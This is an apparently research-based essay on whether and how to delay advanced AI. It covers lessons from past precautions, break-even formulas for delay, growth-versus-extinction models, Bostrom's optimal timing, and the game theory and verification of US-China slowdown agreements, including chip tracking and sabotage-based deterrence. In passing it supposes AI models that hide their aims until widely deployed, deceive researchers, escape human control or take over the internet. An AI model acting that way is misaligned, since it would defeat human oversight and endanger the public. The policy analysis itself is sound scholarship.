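Nobody has made a comparable list for whole technologies. The European study of 88 alleged false alarms is a partial attempt, but it began with cases that critics of regulation had chosen. Another of Hanson's readers observed that a worldwide AI pause would be even harder to judge, because no country would have gone ahead and shown what the others lost by waiting.

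### What separates the good precautions from the bad

| Technology | How far harm could spread | Whether people could undo it | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | A region around the plant | Partly, over decades | Mostly coal and imports, in Germany |
| New medicines | Patients and their unborn children | Sales can stop, but some injuries last | Often nothing that worked |
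| Golden Rice | People who eat it, and neighbouring crops | Mostly, by planting other rice | Capsules and a more varied diet |
| Leaded petrol | Everyone near traffic | The air clears quickly, but brain damage lasts | Ethanol and better refining |
| Asbestos | Workers, their families and people in old buildings | Hardly, since fibres stay in the lungs | Other insulation |
| CFCs | The whole planet | Only over decades | Pumps and other gases |

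The availability of substitutes separates these cases better than whether the harm was bounded. Asbestos mainly harms people who breathe its dust, but it still became a disaster because the cancers appear 20 to 50 years later, so millions of people had been exposed before anyone could count the deaths. Caution did more harm when it sent people back to coal or left them with an untreated disease than when they could buy a different spray can. Governments could not always know in advance how hard a technology would be to replace. Chemical companies had predicted that giving up CFCs would be very costly, but some electronics firms then found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without them.

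Both sides claim that AI has the features that favour their case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect damage that people can mostly repair. Which earlier technology AI resembles also depends heavily on how long the harm would stay hidden. A fault that appeared within days would resemble a bad medicine, whereas a model that concealed its aims until millions of organisations relied on it would be more like asbestos.

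Advocates of restraint argue that some AI deployments could be irreversible, citing published model weights and runaway self-improvement. Their opponents reply that a company can switch off models that run on its own servers, and some add that caution can also do lasting harm. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argues that the surveillance needed for a long pause could damage a society even after the pause ended. He notes that East Germans still vote for socialist parties more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification. The comparison assumes that a pause would need a government like East Germany's, but a short pause under ordinary law would not.

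The sharpest disagreement is over what people would use instead of new frontier models. Since the MIRI treaty would leave today's AI in use, its supporters can compare a halt to giving up CFCs rather than electricity. Advocates of speed reply that there is no substitute for a cure that only a better model would find. Those who worry about China add that if the United States stopped, the world would get Chinese frontier models instead of American ones, much as Germany got coal instead of nuclear power. This argument applies only to a country that stops alone.

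## When delay is worth its cost

People can agree about what caution cost and saved in the past and still disagree about delaying AI, because they put different numbers into the same sum. Suppose a government could hold back advanced AI for one year. Counting only lives, the delay is worth its cost if

r × L > B + q × L

Here r is the amount by which a year's delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, L is the number of people that catastrophe would kill, and B is the number who die because the benefits of AI arrive a year late. In the last term, q is the chance that another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, happens during the year and that AI would have prevented it. For simplicity, we assume that this catastrophe would also kill L people.

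The figures in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| What people fear from AI | L | B | q | Cut in risk that the year must buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 billion | 10 million | 0 | 0.125 percentage points |
| Extinction, though AI would also prevent other extinctions | 8 billion | 10 million | 0.1% | 0.225 points |
| A disaster that kills 1 percent of humanity | 80 million | 10 million | 0 | 12.5 points |
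| An accident on the scale of Chernobyl | 60,000 | 10 million | 0 | No cut is large enough |

If a general cure for cancer comes a year late, 10 million more people die, or 0.125 percent of the world's eight billion. To prevent at least as many expected deaths, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.875 percent. If the worst AI disaster would kill 80 million people, the delay has to lower its probability by at least 12.5 points, which is impossible unless the risk was at least that high to begin with. If the worst disaster would kill 60,000, near the top of the usual estimates for Chernobyl, even a delay that prevented a certain disaster would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

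The policy reverses even though almost nothing changes except L, the size of the loss. Comparing AI with a nuclear power station implicitly assumes a small L, which leads almost automatically to the conclusion that caution results in more deaths. If the comparison starts from human extinction instead, L is so large that almost any delay that reduces the risk is worthwhile.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also makes the benefits lost to delay look small, because a country that gives up the bomb does not forgo medical cures. In a 2023 talk, the Stanford economist Charles Jones called AI fundamentally different from nuclear technology because its risk of extinction comes with enormous possible benefits, according to notes published by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023).

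B is uncertain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. If AI would have prevented all of them, the break-even cut in extinction risk rises to about 0.8 percentage points. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, and delaying AI by a year delays a cancer cure by only a month, the break-even cut falls to about 0.01 points.

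A delay could be worthwhile in its first year but a mistake by its tenth. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett expects the research gains from a pause to shrink as it gets longer, while its downsides may grow.

### Losses without a limit

L can be much larger than the present population if future people count. Barnett notes that two decades earlier, Bostrom thought a utilitarian might accept a delay of "over 10 million years" to lower existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this view treats living people as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation that waited millions of years would be as valuable as one that grew out of today's.

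Climate economists have argued about a more extreme case, in which the expected loss is infinite. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists estimate the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide from limited data, so they cannot rule out extreme values. From his reading of the studies, Weitzman put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 degrees at about 1 percent.

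His theorem depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. If a loss twice as large is always a quarter as likely, each doubling adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. If it is always half as likely, each doubling adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution with this much weight on extreme outcomes fat-tailed.

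Weitzman combined a fat tail with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the danger slightly. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He noted that economists could make the expected loss finite by capping how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer would then depend heavily on the cap, which is very hard to set.

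The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the worst outcome is infinitely bad. Anyone who believed the second condition would give up nearly everything to remove a minute chance of a giant asteroid strike, and people don't. Nordhaus added that governments can learn and change course. If the climate proved unusually sensitive, people would see the warming coming and could cut emissions faster.

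His point about infinity also applies to AI, since the deaths of eight billion people would be an enormous but finite loss. But the point about changing course applies only if there is enough warning, and people who expect a point of no return deny that there will be.

### Catastrophes on both sides of the choice

A very large L does not settle the matter in favour of delay. Dividing the inequality by L gives

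r > B/L + q

As L grows, B/L shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches r > q. The cures and economic growth then stop affecting the decision, which depends only on which of the two risks of catastrophe is larger. If L is infinite, both choices have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. The precautionary principle has the same problem, because it can be invoked against AI or against whatever AI might have prevented.

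Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk from AI against background dangers. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by no more than other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

That depends on q, which may be small. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century, or 0.03 percent a year. q includes only the part of that risk that AI would remove. If AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic virus, q could be negative, and a delay would protect people from both engineered pandemics and AI itself.

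A pause may also create new risks. Barnett fears a global police state, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For instance, governments might exempt national security, which would shift work from companies to militaries, with less oversight and more interest in destructive uses. These effects count toward r, the net reduction in risk. A badly designed pause could make r negative, and it would then be a mistake even if the delay had no other downside.

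### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the risk figure, and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Running the AI for another year adds a tenth to everyone's consumption but reduces their expected remaining life by a hundredth. This is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Americans value it at about six times, on the usual official figures, so in this example society should run the AI until the ratio reaches ten.

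How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and Jones finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. At 2 or above, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk. People who agree about the technology could therefore disagree completely about the policy because they value additional wealth differently. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start the AI at all in any of the three cases.

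The result changes if AI also saves lives. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) reports that even someone with risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction if AI halved death rates. Such a person is comparing death from AI with death from cancer, so the declining value of money doesn't matter, and cures are a much stronger argument for speed than economic growth is.

Jones assumes that the yearly risk stays the same however long society prepares. This is an important limit on using the calculation as a guide to delay, because it rules out people learning how to reduce the risk while they wait.

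### Spending money instead of time

A government might also be able to lower the risk without slowing AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much a selfish present generation should spend to make it safer.

He compares the risk from AI with Covid. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), mostly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

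In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction within ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Applied to the whole world, that reduction would save about 26 million lives in expectation. On the illustrative figures above, a delay of about two and a half years would result in as many deaths.

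Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent, or about $300 billion a year for the United States, in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

Jones concedes that the Covid comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount to spend. A more serious difference is that people had good reason to think staying at home would reduce infections, while nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars of AI research would buy. Jones had to assume a figure, and if money is only a fifth as effective as in his main example, the best amount to spend is nothing.

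### Learning while adoption is slow

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, focus on learning whether a new technology is dangerous. The technology can spread through every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some of the sectors that adopted it would then be unable to stop using it. Nobody knows at first whether the danger is real, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that it is.

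Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, one year without a disaster lowers the 20 percent to about 19.2, and twenty years lower it to about 8.4. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it after a disaster, and would suffer damage worth between one and five times what they produce. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully, starting slowly and speeding up as confidence grows.

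Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, over almost 60 years. This seems to conflict with Jones, who would accept more risk for faster growth. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. In their model, fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters compared with the chance of ruining it. When the possible damage is small, they too favour adopting faster-growing technologies sooner.

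Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly, and perhaps in the wrong sectors, because they bear only part of the harm. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments could improve the outcome by temporarily keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors and leaving the rest unrestricted. These limits would apply only to deployment, so developers could keep building better systems.

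Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that society learns about a technology at the same rate however little people use it, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely. Gans (2024) examines that possibility and comes closer to the opposite conclusion. If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner, and the case for adoption is stronger where people can still reverse it. A hospital may learn more about a diagnostic tool's mistakes from a year of careful use than from a year of waiting. But deploying an AI system would be a terrible way to learn whether it can escape human control, because people might not be able to reverse the deployment if it did.

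### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slow progress can itself be dangerous. They distinguish two types of risk, which Goff (2025) explains. State risk lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. One example is the danger of nuclear war, which lasts as long as countries have nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

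Suppose a society faces a 0.2 percent chance of destruction each year until it develops better defences. If faster growth cuts the wait from 50 years to 25, the total risk falls from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Growth can also make people more willing to sacrifice for safety, because extra purchases matter less to them as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect risk to rise and then fall as societies get richer, and faster growth brings the safer period closer.

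Transition risk gives less reason for speed. If every invention carries a fixed danger, inventing things sooner only brings the danger forward. But haste may make each invention more dangerous. If doubling the pace of experiments quadruples the risk per year, a society finishes them in half the time but at twice the total risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the paper accepts this and concludes that the safest growth rate may be limited but is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

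The abstract of a December 2025 version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), goes further and says the safest rate "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a weaker one against slowing AI in particular. The 2024 version considers accelerating all technologies at once, whereas a government could slow frontier AI and speed up vaccines. Loss of control over a new AI system is also mainly a transition risk, the kind that haste may make worse.

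Critics raised other doubts in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft. One commenter objected that fear of a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. Another cited Yudkowsky's argument that extra people and computers help those building unsafe AI more than those trying to build it safely. If so, general economic growth would make the AI transition more dangerous.

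### Bostrom's surgery patient

People who oppose building superintelligence sometimes compare it with Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it with a risky operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

His 2026 paper considers only people who are alive today. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

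(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best waiting time in years is

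t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, s is the rate at which research shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. A result below zero means launching at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk at the start | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
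| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research makes steady but moderate progress. There is no point in waiting for research that achieves very little, and research that works very fast is soon finished.

However, Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of short delays. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the 62 million implied by his daily figure. He chose 1 in 40 because it gives the right average life expectancy, but most people alive today are far from death, and their risk of dying will rise as they age. With the actual death rate, the best wait is roughly a decade instead of eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by 10 percent a year.

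Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful once a system is ready. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. They would make the easiest discoveries within weeks or months, and progress would then slow. He therefore favours a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then pausing for months, or a small number of years, before full deployment.

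The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not count future generations. In the forum version, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk as well, but left this out to keep the paper from growing even longer. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. He has made one case for waiting millions of years and another for waiting months, and they differ mainly because they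 count different people in L.

### What a year of delay would teach

Even people who agree about L, B and q may disagree about r, how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Amodei believes the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from, but he calls current ones an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His view implies that r was close to zero in 2023 and is now large.

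He puts no number on r, but we can work out how large it must be for a delay to be worthwhile. It equals the present risk multiplied by the share of that risk a year of safety research removes. The typical AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. With B at 10 million and no other catastrophes, a year's research would have to remove only a fortieth of that risk. The typical superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.38 percent, so a year's research would have to remove a third of it. Someone who thinks the danger is small therefore needs far more faith in safety research to favour a delay. Both estimates are poor, and so is the evidence about what safety research achieves. METR can measure how fast models gain the ability to work alone, but nobody has a comparable measure of how fast they become safer.

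A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in extinction risk to be worthwhile. Lifland estimated that Amodei's proposed wait before using new models for AI research would delay full automation by about two months. If the loss per year of delay is the same, the wait would have to lower the chance of extinction by only about 0.02 percentage points.

A discovery lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it. If researchers find that a model deceives people, the model is no safer until they correct the fault or its owner decides not to use it. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary series of tests in which a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. The tests would quickly expose a terrible system but could hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change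 their plans in response to the results.

Amodei's view of 2023 also suits his company, which spent the next three years building more powerful models. His view is plausible for alignment research, but governments could have used an extra year then to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which required studying a better model.

A further difficulty with his argument is that it also supports a later pause. If stronger models teach researchers more, a pause in 2027 should be more productive than one in 2026, just as one in 2026 is better than one in 2023. Bostrom's safety windfall also favours waiting until the system is ready. Amodei wants to slow down sooner because he fears that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Researchers would learn most from a pause just before models become that dangerous, but developers may not recognise that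 point until it has passed.

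## Whether rivals could keep to an agreement to slow down

A country that slows down gains little safety if a rival uses the time to build the same dangerous system. Many supporters of a slowdown therefore want an agreement, above all between the United States and China. Optimists point out that Washington and Moscow limited their missiles while still preparing to destroy each other, and that almost every country gave up the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Pessimists reply that those agreements worked because inspectors could count the missiles and chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and that AI has no equivalent of either. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

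### Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Much of this dispute is about what a country would gain by cheating. Suppose two rivals each choose to slow down or race. The numbers rank the four possible results for one rival, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in two standard games.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Slow down | 4 | 4 |
| Slow down | Slow down | 3 | 3 |
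| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |
| Slow down | Race | 1 | 2 |

The games differ only in whether it is worse to lose the race or to have both sides racing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, losing is worse. Each government then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down together.

In the game of Chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves, a race is the worst result for everyone. A government that is sure its rival will race should therefore slow down. But each would rather the other slowed down, so each has a reason to look reckless, and if neither gives way, they end up in a race.

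Which game fits AI depends on how dangerous leaders think it is. Rivals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if, like those described in a Lawfare essay, they believe that the winner will rule the world and that coming second could mean annihilation. Leaders who think a race would probably end with nobody in control are playing Chicken. Leaders convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to die even if they raced alone, so they would have no reason to cheat.

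Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating. If the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma are treated as amounts, and each country slows down only as long as the other does, a country that cheats gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of a steady 3. Cheating gains it 1 now and loses it 1 in each later round, so it does at least as well by keeping the agreement if, after every round, there is at least an even chance of another.

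Inspection can make honesty pay even in a single round. If inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing too, cheating is worth on average

4 × (1 − d) + 2 × d = 4 − 2d

If winning the race is worth 4 and keeping the agreement is worth 3, cheating brings no advantage once inspectors have a one-in-two chance of catching it. If winning is worth 10, they must catch seven cheats in eight. The chance of another round needed to deter cheating also rises to seven in eight, but a country that won the AI race outright might never have to play another round.

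Punishment is harder in Chicken because a government that thinks a race would be a catastrophe cannot credibly threaten to start one. It needs some other penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage.

### What earlier agreements could check

The Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have been fairly easy to verify. An international authority would have run the world's uranium mines and enrichment plants, which were then enormous, and no country could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project first. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone agreed on the controls. The United States had the most to gain from the plan because it was ahead, and the Soviet Union tested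 its own bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave more countries a reason to comply, because a state without the bomb is safer if its neighbours have none either. IAEA inspectors compare a government's records with the nuclear material they measure, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Until the 1990s they mostly went to sites that governments had declared. Iraq took advantage of this by doing secret weapons work at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency sought wider access and began to look for traces of undeclared work. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Detecting the violation did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

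The closest precedent for a deal between two leading rivals is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors checked the other's compliance. Both gained, because missiles in Europe could have reached their targets within minutes, leaving leaders hardly any time to think. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

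The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding it behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones, so it lost little by complying. Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

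Complying with the Montreal Protocol was much more attractive. An American estimate from the late 1980s put the benefits to the United States of cutting ozone-destroying chemicals at about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country took part, and the costs at about $21 billion, so the United States did not face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other governments had a further reason to join, because members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

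Scientists could also check compliance with the Montreal Protocol from outside a country's borders. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, although governments had declared almost no production. Instruments in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

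Climate agreements show that countries may break their commitments even when others can check on them. Governments can estimate one another's carbon emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, but each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, let them rise well above that level, and announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol. The Paris Agreement has no penalties, and each country chooses its own target.

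### Why people compare chips with plutonium

AI is closer to biology than to missiles, because the same equipment serves peaceful and dangerous work. Advocates of a treaty therefore want to monitor the chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical objects that few organisations can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that only ASML in the Netherlands has built such machines. Inspectors could assign every new chip an ID at the factory and track it to its owner.

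A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the question and reply together take no more than two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server.

It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could record occasional fingerprints of the model they were training. The developer would later give its training data and saved copies of the model to inspectors, who would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Manufacturers would have to build the necessary security into the chips, and owners would have to account for every chip they already had.

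On-site inspectors could do some of this work sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they examine data centres and question employees, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. It argues that hiding a forbidden training run would be about as hard as hiding a take-off from air-traffic control. That is plausible for the largest runs, which need as much electricity as a city, but less so for small ones. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored, use about as much power as four electric ovens.

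The comparison with nuclear material fails in other ways. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and inspectors can tell from a speck of dust how far a plant has enriched its uranium. A chip keeps no comparable trace of its past calculations. A thief who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but one who copies a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. Chip monitoring also becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

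Chips have one advantage over plutonium for enforcing an agreement, because they wear out or become obsolete within several years, while half of any plutonium remains after 24,000 years. A country that could not replace its chips would gradually fall behind.

Evasion of American export controls suggests how a country might get around chip monitoring. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Some Chinese companies instead rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. But China has had strong reason to evade controls that apply only to it. It would have less reason to evade a treaty that bound both countries and let Chinese inspectors look for American violations.

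Rivals can also develop inspection methods together before they trust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to limit the size of such tests but disagreed about how to measure it, and the agreement came into force only in 1990, after they had settled on methods. American and Chinese engineers could similarly practise catching each other cheating in a data centre that held nothing secret. They would have to take care that neither side learned how to break into the other's systems.

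### Whether the United States needs an agreement

Some advocates of pacing think the United States could slow down without waiting for China. The most detailed case is *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), an October article for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and argues that the US could slow down and stay ahead, because its main advantage is a multiyear lead in computing power, while its lead in research is only a few months.

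The article estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the computing power might make research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same square-root rule, an American laboratory that gave up half its research computing would still be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one.

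Slowing research would also free chips for other uses. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and China spends half a unit on research. If all American research together also used half a unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China.

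A steadier pace might not delay developers much. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and better pacing might have prevented some of these.

Estimates of the computing lead vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of capacity and China 12 percent, or a little over six to one, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one. Parrack's conclusion would hold at either ratio, and depends more on whether China can steal American models. Parrack concedes that a lead means little if a rival can quickly copy it, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing. The article also assumes that having more AI systems is a large advantage when both countries' systems are about equally capable. That may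 be true in business, but a defender with several AI guards for every Chinese attacker could still lose if one attacker found a vulnerability that all the guards had missed.

Lifland objects that making AI safe will take longer than any American lead would allow, and this objection holds even if Forethought's figures are right. A country that wants to stay ahead can slow down only until its rival begins to catch up, and then must go at least as fast as the rival. A lead in computing power may be enough if researchers need one more year, but if they need ten, the United States would have to stop China too, overtake it again or accept second place.

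The essay *America First* argues that coordination matters only if China could overtake the United States. That is true of the contest for power, but a Chinese system that escaped human control could harm Americans even if the United States had better models, so an agreement would also protect them from China's mistakes.

Parrack and Lifland both favour limits on the computing power companies use for research, and Lifland prefers these limits to Amodei's capability thresholds. To check a rival's compliance, a government would need to know both how many chips there were and what they were being used for.

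Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to reach an understanding with China on safety if it keeps its computing lead, partly through tighter export controls. The 1987 missile treaty gives this view some support, since Moscow agreed to it after the United States had placed new missiles in Western Europe. But Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and China already calls the latest chip restrictions "economic coercion".

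### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might also restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an AI version of mutual assured destruction. A state that wanted to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to bombing data centres. The threat of such attacks would reduce the reward for racing while the other side slows down, and give a government that fears a race a way to punish cheating.

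A nuclear power can retaliate after its rival launches, but a state might be unable to respond once its rival had superintelligence. It would have to attack before then, based on what its spies believed.

Critics doubt that spies would detect a breakthrough, which might come from a better algorithm known only inside one laboratory or from a training run that looked like all the others. It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance, because companies already use AI to improve AI and nobody has agreed on how much of this is too much. A government would attack ordinary commercial research if it set the limit low, and might attack too late if it set the limit high.

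Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet virus, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have created, destroyed around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. An AI developer could keep copies of its model in several countries and resume training elsewhere. Bombing its data centres would be harder to recover from, but it could start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to bomb them is hard to believe. A country that feared sabotage might also hide its project or hurry to finish it.

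Supporters can answer that deterrence need not be certain to work. A company that expected repeated sabotage might find a race less profitable, and its government might prefer inspections to constant attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on which actions would provoke which response, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would make a crisis less dangerous, but they require a good deal of cooperation from governments that are threatening each other.

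The events of 2026 also showed that states may mistake an accident for an attack if they expect their rivals to attack AI laboratories. Christopher LaRoche, who has written about the limits of the nuclear analogy, asked in November how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a break-in to sensitive infrastructure by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

### The US-China dialogue

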